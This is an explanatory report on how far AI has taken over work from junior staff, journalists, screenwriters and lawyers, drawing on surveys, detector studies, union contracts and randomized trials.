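Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the routine, easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, and they cite theoretical work by Ide and by Garicano and Rayo. In an invented example, a junior lawyer costs a firm $80,000 a year, including the time a senior spends correcting her, and her routine drafts are worth $60,000. The firm hopes to recover the $20,000 loss once she can handle clients. If a model can write the same drafts for $5,000, hers are worth only that much to the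 firm, and its loss grows to $75,000. The firm then needs to be much surer that she will stay, but she may well leave, because a rival that didn't pay for her training can offer her more. Each firm might therefore prefer that another firm train the experienced lawyers it will want in 2034.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on knowledge learned from books and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on know-how gained through practice. But the first pattern mostly disappears when they account for education, and they call the comparison "purely suggestive".

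The shortage may also not come. Firms may find cheaper ways to train people, and a junior who can ask a model to explain a contract may need less of a partner's time. If experienced editors become scarce, their pay should rise and make training worthwhile again, though several years late. If models become good enough to do senior work too, firms will need fewer seniors, which would be worse for writers than a shortage.

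Nobody can observe the shortage yet, because the people employers did not hire in 2024 would not be senior by now. Early signs should appear in the next age group up, since people who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT came out were 25 to 29 in June 2026. Among 26-to-30-year-olds, employment has grown about 5 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. That gap could be due to chance and is much smaller than the 18 points among 22-to-25-year-olds. If it widens over the next few years, the beginners who were not hired will have failed to catch up. If it stays small, many of them will probably have been hired a little later.

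## How much of journalists' work has AI taken over?

Payroll records cover too few journalists to show what AI has done to their jobs, but researchers can also look at what newspapers publish. In the summer of 2025, about 9% of new articles on American newspaper sites seemed to contain text written by AI, and the share was much higher at local papers than at national ones. That probably amounts to only 1% or 2% of reporters' working time, because they spend most of the week on work other than writing. Search engines that answer readers' questions directly may be a bigger threat to journalists' jobs.

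### What newsrooms give to models

The most reliable survey of how journalists use AI, the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, covered a broadly representative sample of 1,004 journalists between August and November 2024. Of these, 56% used AI for work at least once a week, mostly for tasks such as transcribing interviews.

| Task | Use AI for it at least monthly | Use AI for it daily |
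|---|---|---|
| Transcription or captioning | 49% | 8% |
| Translation | 33% | 5% |
| Grammar checking or copy-editing | 30% | 14% |
| Story research | 22% | 4% |
| Parts of articles, such as headlines | 16% | 4% |
| Fact-checking or assessing sources | 12% | under 4% |
| First drafts of articles | 10% | under 4% |

The daily figures are a better indicator of how much work AI does than the monthly figures, which include journalists who asked it for only one headline last month. But even the daily figures don't measure how many hours of work AI does.

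More journalists have since started using AI. Cision and Muck Rack, which sell software to publicists, both survey journalists every year. RBR's *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption* reports that the share of Cision's respondents who use no AI fell from 33% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. In Muck Rack's survey it fell from 23% to 18%, according to Media Minute's *Tool Of The Trade*. Neither company's respondents are necessarily typical of journalists, so the surveys are better evidence that AI use is rising than of how many journalists use it.

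Some journalists may be turning to AI because their newsrooms have already lost staff. In Cision's survey, 49% of respondents named shrinking budgets, staff cuts and growing workloads as a leading challenge, up from 29% a year earlier. If a study found more AI use in newsrooms with fewer staff, that could therefore be because staff cuts led to AI use, rather than the reverse.

The time saved has not obviously gone into better work. In the British survey, frequent users of AI were more likely than others to say they spent too much time on low-level tasks. Prompting a model and checking its output may create new chores, or overloaded journalists may be the ones who try AI. The Reuters Institute's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

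Newsrooms still rely on people to interview sources, win their trust and attend events in person. Attendance may be the easiest of these to automate, because many councils stream their meetings and a model can summarise the recording. But the summary will miss conversations that happen off camera, such as a developer talking privately to the mayor afterwards. The newspaper also remains legally responsible for what it prints.

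### AI text in American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text, labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and another 3.9% mixed, meaning that some passages looked human and others didn't.

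AI detectors sometimes flag text that a person wrote. The maker of the detector Pangram puts this error rate at 0.001% for news, and outside researchers put it at 0.08%. Russell and colleagues tested Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly any newspaper writers had access to chatbots. It flagged five, or 0.10%. Even at that rate, only about 170 of the roughly 17,000 news articles Pangram flagged would be mistakes.

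Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, so a comparison with a rival detector, GPTZero, is useful. In a sample of 1,000 articles, GPTZero agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78.4% of its "AI" labels. At those rates, GPTZero would reject about a fifth of the articles Pangram flagged in the full collection and add some that Pangram had passed, flagging about 8.6% of all articles. The overall share therefore looks sound, but the label on any single article is less certain.

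Pangram flagged AI text in 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It flagged 28% of weather articles and 16% of those on science and technology, but only about 5% of those on crime and law. It flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of which were in Spanish. The rate also varied by owner, and was above 15% at Boone Newsmedia, a chain of local papers, but below 1% at Hearst. Only 1,453 of the 34,608 writers in the collection had any flagged work.

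These figures alone are weak evidence about jobs. Pangram cannot distinguish an article that a model wrote from a reporter's findings from one that involved no reporting. One outlet, the Argonaut, seemed to consist entirely of AI articles under the names of invented reporters. Such a site raises the AI share without necessarily putting anyone out of work, and so does using a language model for weather reports that a simpler program used to write.

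The share of articles that are AI-generated also overstates AI's share of journalists' work. The reporter in the earlier example spends 8 of 40 hours writing and cutting stories. If the AI-generated articles would have taken as long to write as the others, models did about 5% of that writing, which is 25 minutes a week or 1% of the job. Counting every mixed article as wholly AI-written raises the share of the job to nearly 2%. Both figures describe 2025, and use has probably grown since.

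### The errors that get published

Russell and colleagues also read 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written, looking for hallucinations. They found at least one in 41 of the AI articles and in five of the human ones. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates.

AI may not be responsible for the whole difference. The articles came from different papers and covered different subjects, and a paper with no copy editor will print more mistakes whoever writes the stories. But weak editing alone seems unlikely to produce a gap of 41 to five. The rate is also far above what experts noticed in GDPval, but there the models had the source files, and graders were choosing the better piece of work, not searching for false claims.

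Newspapers seldom tell readers when AI has helped to write an article. Of 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, only seven disclosed it, and 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on AI. Reporters who don't use AI can still publish AI-generated text when they quote other people. Russell and colleagues cite a Calexico Chronicle article that was apparently written by a person but included an official's quotation that a model had probably composed.

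### A rewrite desk in Cleveland

AI can let a newsroom cover more if it does the writing and reporters spend the saved time reporting. Cleveland's Plain Dealer comes closest to an example. Intelligibberish's *The 184-Year-Old Newspaper Using AI to Write Its Stories* (2026) describes the paper's AI rewrite desk, which turns reporters' raw material into finished copy. Newspapers once employed rewrite men to do this, writing stories at the office from facts that reporters phoned in from places such as courthouses.

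If such a desk saved each reporter six of the eight hours a week spent on writing, after subtracting the time needed to check the copy, seven reporters would gain 42 hours a week between them. That is slightly more than one extra reporter could work, but the paper could instead cover the same amount of news with six reporters.

The Plain Dealer lost 329 staff over three decades, mostly before language models could write a usable story. The desk can at best restore a small part of the reporting those staff did, and it is hard to establish whether it has. In the British survey, journalists who never used AI were the most satisfied with the time they spent on complex and creative work.

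### What happened at McClatchy

McClatchy, which owns 29 daily newspapers in 14 American states, also used to say AI was compatible with more reporting. What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis* reports the company's claim that it had 35 more reporter positions than a year earlier. Then, in September 2026, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised journalists and media workers at 17 publications. The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026) gives the share of unionised staff laid off as about 40%, but Noveck (2026), in *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close*, cites the union for a figure of 30%.

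Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*, reports that the Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and 3 of its 4 editors in the cuts. The News Tribune in Tacoma lost the reporter who covered city hall and local schools. The Miami Herald lost its city hall reporter, and its Spanish-language sister paper lost its entire writing staff.

Two months later, on 6 November, McClatchy executives told staff at a virtual meeting that the company would rebuild itself around AI. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) draws on a recording of the meeting. The executives said that paid digital subscribers had fallen by 17% and unique visitors by 39% over the past year. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, described an "AI-native operating model" that would put AI agents into the daily workflow and automate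 "non-core as well as core functions". Executives also presented four new websites, on true crime, coastal living, the outdoors and college sports, which carry AI-generated articles and sponsored content.

McClatchy's explanations for the layoffs give reasons other than AI, and they don't fit together well. An unnamed person close to the decision told The New York Times that the layoffs were about "business performance in some areas" and not about AI. In a memo that Noveck saw, the head of local news wrote that McClatchy had kept up its investment in local reporters for five years but that subscribers had not shown enough interest. The company told the Idaho union that the cuts were not due to an inability to afford the wages. Yet its finance chief told the November meeting that debt payments already consume much of its profitability, according to *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy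 after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Dorsey said the AI plan could "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat".

McClatchy has legal reasons to choose its words about the layoffs carefully. An American employer that says in contract talks that it can't afford a union's demands may have to open its books to the union. McClatchy's contracts in Idaho and Washington also forbid it to replace staff with AI, so admitting that AI drove the layoffs would give the unions a case. Its denials could still be true, but it would probably have made similar ones if they were false.

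The jobs that disappeared are better evidence of how much work AI has taken over. McClatchy's main newsroom tool, the Content Scaling Agent, mostly summarises articles that staff have already written. It can't do the work of the reporter who covered Tacoma's city hall, and without her it has fewer articles to summarise. A union leader at the paper says it no longer has a dedicated city reporter, so McClatchy seems to have dropped that work instead of automating it. It is more plausible that AI replaced staff in an earlier round of cuts. The media newsletter Status reported that McClatchy closed its Washington bureau and its whole real-time news operation in November 2025. Quick write-ups of breaking news are much easier for a model than council reporting.

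Reporters may also have lost their jobs because publishers wanted money for AI. A publisher can cut jobs to fund software and new websites, even if the software does none of the work of the people who leave. A statement that AI did not drive the cuts could then be misleading, even if AI tools replaced no one.

McClatchy was struggling long before its AI plan. It was already cutting jobs in 2018, and it went bankrupt in 2020, when the hedge fund Chatham Asset Management bought it. The American newspaper industry has been shrinking for two decades, and other news organisations also cut staff in the summer of 2026, including USA Today's owner and the Associated Press, which moved 19 video jobs to India. Without a similar company that had the same debts but no AI plan to compare it with, nobody can say how many of McClatchy's 90 journalists would have kept their jobs if it had not adopted the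 plan.

AI-written articles may nonetheless be taking up more of McClatchy's pages. Originality.ai, which makes an AI detector, estimated that AI may have generated up to 20% of the articles in the company's papers in recent months, though such detectors are imprecise. The Miami Herald hired an "AI-Assisted Reporter" in 2025 to oversee AI-written material, but an employee told Mills Rodrigo in July 2026 that the hire was now simply reporting on real estate.

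### Readers who don't click

McClatchy's 39% fall in visitors raises the possibility that other companies' AI harmed its journalists. Since May 2024, Google has placed AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. Someone who wants to know when a bridge will reopen can read the date there without visiting the website of the local paper that reported it.

The best measurement comes from a two-week randomized trial with 1,000 users by the economists Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google's AI summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%. Users were no more satisfied with the results. A second experiment, by Wang and colleagues, also found fewer visits to publishers and no better experience for users, according to Lazuk's *Examining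 New Research* (2026).

Google has argued that the lost clicks were worth little because they came from people who would have left the page immediately. If so, the remaining visits should be longer and more engaged than visits from searches without a summary. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, reports that an updated version of Agarwal and Sen's study found no measurable difference in how long people stayed, how often they left immediately or how often they went back to searching. This weakens Google's argument, although the study could have missed a small difference.

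Links inside the summaries do little to make up for the loss. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing data from 900 American adults and found that they clicked a source cited in a summary in about 1% of visits.

The effect on a site's total traffic is much smaller than 38%, because many searches show no summary and many readers don't arrive from Google. Researchers at the University of Washington estimated that AI Overviews reduced search visits to Wikipedia by about 5% (Southern, 2026, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*). This figure is diluted, according to their paper, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), because much of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from outside the United States and its data combine Google with other search engines. Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure.

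News sites seem to have lost more. Digital Content Next, a trade group for publishers, found that its members' visits from Google search fell by a median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025 compared with a year earlier. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The 89% figure is the worst case rather than the average, and publishers have an interest in showing the regulator large losses.

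A rough calculation suggests AI Overviews cannot explain most of McClatchy's fall. Suppose 40% of a newspaper's visits come from Google searches and half of those searches now show a summary. If the summaries cut clicks by 38%, the paper loses 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.38, or about 8% of its visits. It would lose 38% only if every visit came from Google and every search showed a summary. Chatbots, Google's other AI features and readers leaving because the paper covered less could also add to the loss.

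Older trends also overlap with the arrival of AI search. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) tracked large news sites and found that before May 2024 they were losing direct visitors, while visits from search held roughly steady. After that, both fell. But Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024, which could have reduced search visits by itself. The same paper found no distinct drop in job postings for editorial staff after generative AI arrived. That suggests publishers had not yet responded to lost traffic by advertising fewer jobs, though the paper's data end well before the cuts of 2026.

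People appear to want news from journalists while increasingly getting information from AI. In a 2026 Reuters Institute survey of nine countries, 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% a year earlier, but only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). This reluctance gives publishers a reason to keep reporters, but it won't bring in the money to pay them if readers take the facts from a summary and never reach the paper.

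Publishers have had little help from the courts. In September 2025 a US judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised search declined to let publishers keep their work out of its AI products, because no publisher had testified. *No Cure Without Evidence* (Radsch, 2026) argues that Agarwal and Sen have now supplied the evidence, too late for that case but in time for investigations in the European Union, Britain, Brazil and India. Google is testing licensing deals and payments. *A landmark study of AI in newsrooms* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a review of 160 newsroom AI projects, which concluded that newsrooms worry most about AI's threat to their business and "have built the least for it".

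### What union contracts require

Some American journalists have won limits on AI in their union contracts. Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future* describes the contract ratified in July 2026 at McClatchy papers in Washington and Idaho. The contract forbids the company to replace staff with AI or use AI to impersonate journalists, and protects staff from discipline for a chatbot's mistakes. Journalists at the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania won the right to keep their names off AI-assisted stories.

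A byline tells readers who stands behind an article. When McClatchy introduced its summarising tool in the spring of 2026, reporters at several papers refused to let it use their names, and many managers put editors' names on the summaries instead. How a paper credited the original reporter depended on its union. The Miami Herald, where the contract gives reporters control over their bylines, labelled the stories as produced by AI from the reporter's original work, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. The Centre Daily Times, which had no union then, credited "reporting by" the journalist.

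Many contracts also require notice, usually 30 days, before a newspaper introduces new technology. Unions in Sacramento, Idaho and Washington filed grievances because McClatchy had launched the tool without giving notice. Arbitrators settle such disputes when the two sides can't, and they have at least one precedent. In 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its union contract by publishing AI-generated summaries and reports without the required notice and human oversight.

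A ban on replacing people is harder to enforce. The Sacramento Bee's contract says that AI cannot "directly" lead to layoffs, and reporter Ariane Lange pointed out how much room that word leaves. The Idaho Statesman's contract is stricter, and a columnist the paper laid off said the union would go to arbitration if AI took over members' work. To win, the union would have to show that a model now does what the ten lost reporters did, which it could not do if McClatchy simply stopped covering the subject. A newspaper's contract also cannot stop readers from getting the story from Google.

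## How much of screenwriters' work has AI taken over?

AI seems to have taken over very little of screenwriters' work, although they have lost a great deal of work since 2023. Television writing jobs fell by 42% in a single season, mostly because companies made fewer series. The screenwriters' union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), has one contract with the companies that make most American films and television series, and since 2023 that contract has limited how the companies can use AI. In 2025 the guild said it had seen no evidence of studios having models write their scripts, and it would want to expose any studio that did this. There is less evidence about scripts written outside the guild's contract, where its rules don't apply.

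### How a script gets written and paid for

A film studio usually buys a script in steps. *So Here's the Deal*, an article in the Writers Guild magazine *Written By*, describes deals that pay separately for a treatment (an outline in prose), a first draft, a rewrite and a polish, plus a bonus if the writer is credited. The studio can hire different writers for different steps, so several may work on a film one after another.

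A television series usually starts with a pilot, or trial episode. If the company orders more, it hires a writers' room, a group that plans the season together and then divides up the episodes. The ranks in the room run from staff writer to showrunner, who is in charge of the whole series. Some writers also work on set, changing scenes when a location falls through or an actor can't make a line work.

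The University of York's *The Screenwriter's Conundrum* (2026) describes residuals, the payments writers receive on top of the script fee each time a work is shown again, sold abroad or put on a new platform, and warns that streaming services would prefer to make a single upfront payment. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) contract does require streaming residuals. Under the rates that took effect in May 2026, the writer of an hour-long, high-budget Netflix episode can expect $89,370 over three years, according to the WGA's summary of its latest agreement.

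A writer credited for the script but not the story has received only part of the residual. The 2026 agreement ends this deduction for episodes on which nobody has a story credit. The guild says this raises the writer's fixed residual by 44% to 54%, so the story must have been worth about a third of the total, or roughly $30,000 on the Netflix episode.

A model could reduce these payments even if it wrote bad scripts. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for a first draft and $40,000 for a rewrite. A producer has a model generate a draft, then hires a writer to rewrite it. If the draft is poor, she replaces nearly all of it and does most of the work of a first draft for 40% of the fee. If the model's draft counted as source material, as a novel does when a writer adapts it, she might also lose the story credit and the residuals that would later come with it. Freelancers who now correct generated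 articles for less than they used to earn writing them are in much the same position, but without a union contract.

### What the 2023 agreement says about AI

The guild's contract with the studios, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), sets the minimum fees and conditions that companies must offer. The guild was about to renegotiate it when ChatGPT came out, and AI was one of the reasons its members went on strike from May to September 2023. John Rogers, who co-chairs the AI committee of the guild's western branch, says the studios at first refused even to discuss protections against AI. The resulting rules, which the guild's magazine, Written By, set out in 2025, address the threat of the cheap rewrite almost point by point.

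| Rule in the 2023 MBA | What it means for a writer who receives a generated draft |
|---|---|
| An AI program is not a writer, and its output is not "literary material" | The company can't treat the draft as an earlier writer's script |
| Generated text does not count as assigned material when the company sets the fee | She gets $100,000 in the example, not $40,000 |
| Generated text is not source material for credits | The draft can't reduce her credit |
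| Generated text can't disqualify her from separated rights | She keeps the rights that come with original work, such as payments for sequels |
| The company must tell her if material it gives her is AI-generated or contains generated text | She knows when the other rules apply |
| The company can't force her to use a program such as ChatGPT | She decides whether to use one |

Studios can still generate scripts under these rules, but they lose most of the saving, since a studio that hands a guild writer a generated draft must pay her as if she had started from a blank page. To save the full fee, a studio would have to film the model's script without hiring a writer. US copyright law discourages this because it protects only work with a human author, so rivals could copy a script that no person wrote.

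The disclosure rule is probably the hardest to enforce. A producer could ask a model for three new scenes, retype them and send them to the writer as his own notes. She may suspect it, but she can't check his computer.

The guild has met separately with each major studio to ask how it might use AI, as the 2023 agreement requires. By 2025 it had seen no evidence that the studios were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work on such material. This is reassuring, but the guild relies on what studios tell it and what members notice, and models have improved a lot since then. Still, a writer whose fee shrank because of a generated draft would have good reason to report it, and the guild has asked members to do so.

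### Why television jobs disappeared

The WGA's *Writer Employment Snapshot*, which covers every series under the guild's contract, reports 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 1,319 fewer than a year earlier. If models were doing part of a writers' room's work, each series would need fewer writers. The last column of the table, calculated from the guild's figures, is therefore a rough test of AI's effect.

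| Season | Series | Writing jobs | Jobs per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 345 | 3,011 | 8.7 |
| 2019–20 | 345 | 2,722 | 7.9 |
| 2022–23 | 362 | 3,138 | 8.7 |
| 2023–24 | 228 | 1,819 | 8.0 |

Most of the jobs were lost because there were fewer series. If the 228 series of 2023–24 had each employed as many writers as those of the year before, there would have been about 1,980 jobs. Fewer series account for about 1,160 of the 1,319 lost jobs, or 88%, and smaller staffs for the other 160 or so. Even the smaller staffs may have nothing to do with AI, because writers' rooms were about the same size in 2019–20, when no model could write a usable scene.

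The dates also make AI an unlikely cause. The guild assigns each series to the season when it airs, and writers usually finish scripts months earlier. They must have written many of the autumn 2023 scripts before the strike, when ChatGPT was only a few months old.

Junior TV writers lost a slightly larger share of jobs than senior ones. According to TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes*, jobs fell by 46% at the lower level, 42% in the middle and 40% at the top. If lower-level jobs had fallen at the overall rate, there would have been only 32 more of them. In American payroll records, by contrast, the job shortfall in occupations exposed to AI was concentrated among young workers.

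The Writers Guild of America blames the decline in writing jobs on viewers cancelling cable, the studios' slowness to settle the strike, and a rush to make streaming series followed by a retreat when investors wanted faster profits. Meredith Stiehm, then president of the guild's western branch, told NPR that the retreat started in 2022, before the strike, after Netflix lost subscribers and it became clear that streaming was not making money (Michigan Public, 2024). The guild is not a neutral judge of the studios. But its account of the decline doesn't mention AI, although it has campaigned against AI since 2023 and would have had good reason to name it as a cause if members were losing jobs to it.

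The 2023 strike lasted 148 days and would have cut jobs in any year. If it were the main cause of the decline, work should have come back afterwards, but employment seems to have been even lower in 2025. TheWrap (2024) reports that 6,835 writers had income in 2022, the peak, and 5,501 in 2023, when their total earnings fell by about 32% to $1.29 billion. WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time*, a short summary of a Deadline article, says that 27% fewer members of the Writers Guild of America West reported any earnings in 2025 than at the peak. If that peak is TheWrap's figure of 6,835, about 5,000 writers had work in 2025, some 500 fewer than in 2023.

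The end of the streaming boom can explain the decline in working writers, but the strike can't, because the decline lasted two years longer than the strike did. The 2022 peak was also an unusual starting point, with 80% more writers working than 30 years earlier. Even 5,000 working writers would be about 30% more than in that earlier period.

AI is a more plausible cause of job losses in 2025 than in 2023, because models had improved by then. A count of writers with any earnings can't show whether AI was responsible, since it doesn't distinguish smaller writers' rooms from fewer series. Repeating the calculation of jobs per series for later seasons would help. If companies were ordering as many series as before but hiring five writers for each instead of eight, AI could well be the cause, but so could ordinary cost-cutting.

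The changes in film employment look a little more like what AI might cause. Studios released 198 films under the guild's contract in 2022 and 197 in 2024, but the number of screenwriters working in the first nine months of each year fell by 15%, from 1,947 to 1,651. Their total earnings fell by only 6%, so average earnings per writer rose from about $183,000 to about $202,000, without adjusting for inflation. The figures might look like this if producers were using models for polishes and other small jobs.

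These figures would also look like this if studios had simply commissioned fewer scripts, because a film released in 2024 may have started as a script years earlier. Screenwriters' troubles also began before language models were useful. The Los Angeles Times' *Despite streaming boom, median writer pay has fallen in last decade* (2023) reported that their pay had fallen 14% in five years after inflation, as studios released fewer films and cinema audiences declined. Full-year figures in WGA West's *2025 WGA Inclusion Report* (2025) show 2,445 working screenwriters in 2020 and 2,149 in 2024, a fall of 12%.

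Writers who lose work can also lose their health insurance. To qualify for the guild's plan, a writer has had to earn $46,759 in a year under its contract, and the threshold will rise to $53,773 in July 2027. The guild says the change is necessary partly because the contraction has left more writers relying on credits from earlier years, which bring no new money into the fund.

### Can a model write a script worth filming?

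Studios may have held back partly because the early scripts were poor. In *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models* (2023), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues had 15 theatre and film professionals write with Dramatron, a program from the AI company DeepMind. Language models of the time did not stay coherent over long texts, so Dramatron built each script in stages. From a one-sentence summary of the story, it generated a title, then characters, a list of scenes, descriptions of the locations and finally the dialogue. The writer could edit the text or ask for another version at each stage.

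The professionals found Dramatron useful for ideas and for sketching a story's world, but thought its writing was formulaic and short on subtext. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether Dramatron sped up their work or improved their scripts. It is better treated as a record of what writers disliked about the models of 2022.

Comparisons of prose fiction measure quality more directly. For *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues had ten creative writing experts judge 48 short stories, some by professional authors and some by models, on 14 yes-or-no tests. The models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the professionals'.

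A year later, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon found that the result could be reversed. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), writers with graduate training and three leading chatbots each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. 159 readers, some trained in writing, compared the passages without knowing their source. When the chatbots worked only from a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, while the untrained readers were divided.

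The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. This time the trained readers preferred the model's passages, by a wide margin for matching the author's style and a smaller one for quality, and the other readers also shifted toward them. The extra training and the writing cost a median of $81 per author.

The experiment is weaker evidence about film than about prose. The human writers were imitating somebody else, which is not what they do best, and 450 words is perhaps two or three pages of a script that may run to 110. A scene that reads well alone can still fail because it gives away the ending or because nothing in it matters later in the film. Newer models keep track of long texts much better than Dramatron could, so length is a weaker objection than it used to be. But these tests don't show whether a model can write a story that holds an audience for two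 hours, or revise one when the director wants a different ending.

The study matters to screenwriters mostly because studios hold the kind of material that produced the improvement and changed the trained readers' minds. They have large libraries of scripts by the people they employ, and in many cases they own the copyright. One company might have six seasons of scripts by a single showrunner.

### What the 2026 agreement adds

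The newest MBA, which runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, deals with part of this problem. Members approved it in April 2026 with 90% in favour, according to the WGA (2026). It keeps all the 2023 rules on AI and also requires a company to notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system to create outputs. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment for writers, according to the WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*.

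The rule gives the guild no veto over licences and doesn't guarantee writers any of the money. It also covers only licences for commercial systems. A studio that trained a private model on its own library might not be licensing anything, and would then apparently have no duty to tell the guild. If the studio gave a writer the model's draft, the 2023 rules would still protect that writer's fee and credit, but they wouldn't help the showrunner whose scripts had trained the model unless she was the writer it hired.

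Because the companies hold the copyright, writers also depend on them to object when AI developers train on scripts without permission. The guild has pressed studio chief executives to "come off the sidelines" and, according to Written By, has endorsed federal legislation that would require AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on.

Other changes in the 2026 agreement may matter for AI, although the guild doesn't present them that way. A writer whose contract is for a "page-one rewrite", which replaces all or nearly all of an existing script, must now get at least $57,500 on a high-budget film and $31,500 on a low-budget one. This narrows the gap between the price of a draft and the price of a rewrite, whether a person or AI wrote the old version. Studios must also instruct producers that only the person named in the contract can ask for rewrites. Writers have long complained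 about unpaid rewrites for producers, and a producer who can generate an alternative scene in a minute may well ask for more of them.

Four years is a long time for an agreement about AI, and in 2026 the guild focused mostly on a health fund that was running short of money. The two sides can still amend the contract before 2030 through a joint committee, which the memorandum of agreement retains (WGA, 2026). But the companies would have to agree to any change, and the guild usually wins such changes by being ready to strike when a contract expires.

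### Work outside the rules

The MBA protects people who write scripts, but a model could also do some of the reading. Studios and agencies receive far more scripts than their executives can read, so they pay readers to write "coverage", a summary of the script with a recommendation to pursue it or pass. A model can summarise a script in seconds, and the guild's AI rules, which concern written material given to writers, don't appear to stop a studio from using one for this. Coverage is also easy to separate from other work, because the reader can do it alone from the text. Mistakes are hard to catch, since hardly anyone goes back to a script that a reader has rejected. If a model used for coverage favours familiar stories, it might harm the writer of an odd but brilliant script more than a model that writes scripts would.

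The guild also worries about software that transcribes pitch meetings, where writers present ideas they hope to be hired to write. A transcript gives the company a written version of the idea, which it would otherwise have to pay for. *Written By* therefore advises writers to refuse consent to AI transcription on Zoom.

Much scriptwriting falls outside the MBA, including most corporate videos, YouTube channels and many foreign productions. Some employers outside it have accepted the same AI rules. Written By's *New PBS Contract Signals Progress* reports that writers on shows for the public broadcaster PBS won them at the end of 2024. Without such a contract, no rules like those of 2023 prevent a company from generating a draft with AI and paying a writer a small fee to fix it.

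Microdramas, which are short serials made for phones, look especially exposed to automation. They tell melodramatic stories in dozens of episodes of a minute or two, each ending on a cliffhanger. A company can test many of them cheaply, drop the ones that nobody watches and order more of the rest. That makes microdramas more like product descriptions than hour-long dramas, and the 450 words that ChatGPT handled well would fill most of an episode. This judgement is based on the format, not on evidence that microdrama companies have replaced writers with models.

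## How much of lawyers' drafting has AI taken over?

Language models speed up legal drafting, but they have not noticeably reduced the work that clients pay lawyers to do. The largest American law firms billed almost as many hours in 2025 as in 2024 and earned 13% more, and companies have not moved legal work in-house any faster than before. The clearest change is among people without a lawyer, who appeared in about 12% of federal civil cases in 2022 and nearly 17% in 2025, excluding cases brought by prisoners. Chatbots that can write a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, are a likely reason.

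Most contracts and legal memos are confidential, so researchers can't run an AI detector over them, as they can with newspaper articles, to count how many a model wrote. Lawyers do use AI, though. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (Swoopes, Gu and Glassman, 2025) reports interviews with 22 legal professionals from the researchers' own networks, 20 of whom used a commercial assistant such as ChatGPT. LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026) cites a survey by LexisNexis UK, which sells legal AI, in which 15% of lawyers at large commercial firms said they depended on AI completely. Neither figure measures how much of the drafting a model does.

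### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) describes the first randomized trial of legal work with a language model, run in the summer of 2023. After several hours of training, sixty Minnesota law students each did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer, some with GPT-4 and some without. Graders marked the work without knowing which tasks had been done with GPT-4.

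| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4-point scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | −24% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | −12% |

Even the largest gain in quality was smaller than the difference between a B and a B plus. On the tasks where GPT-4 helped, weaker students gained more than stronger ones, while fast and slow students saved about the same amount of time. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), an exam study by two of the same researchers, found that GPT-4 helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays.

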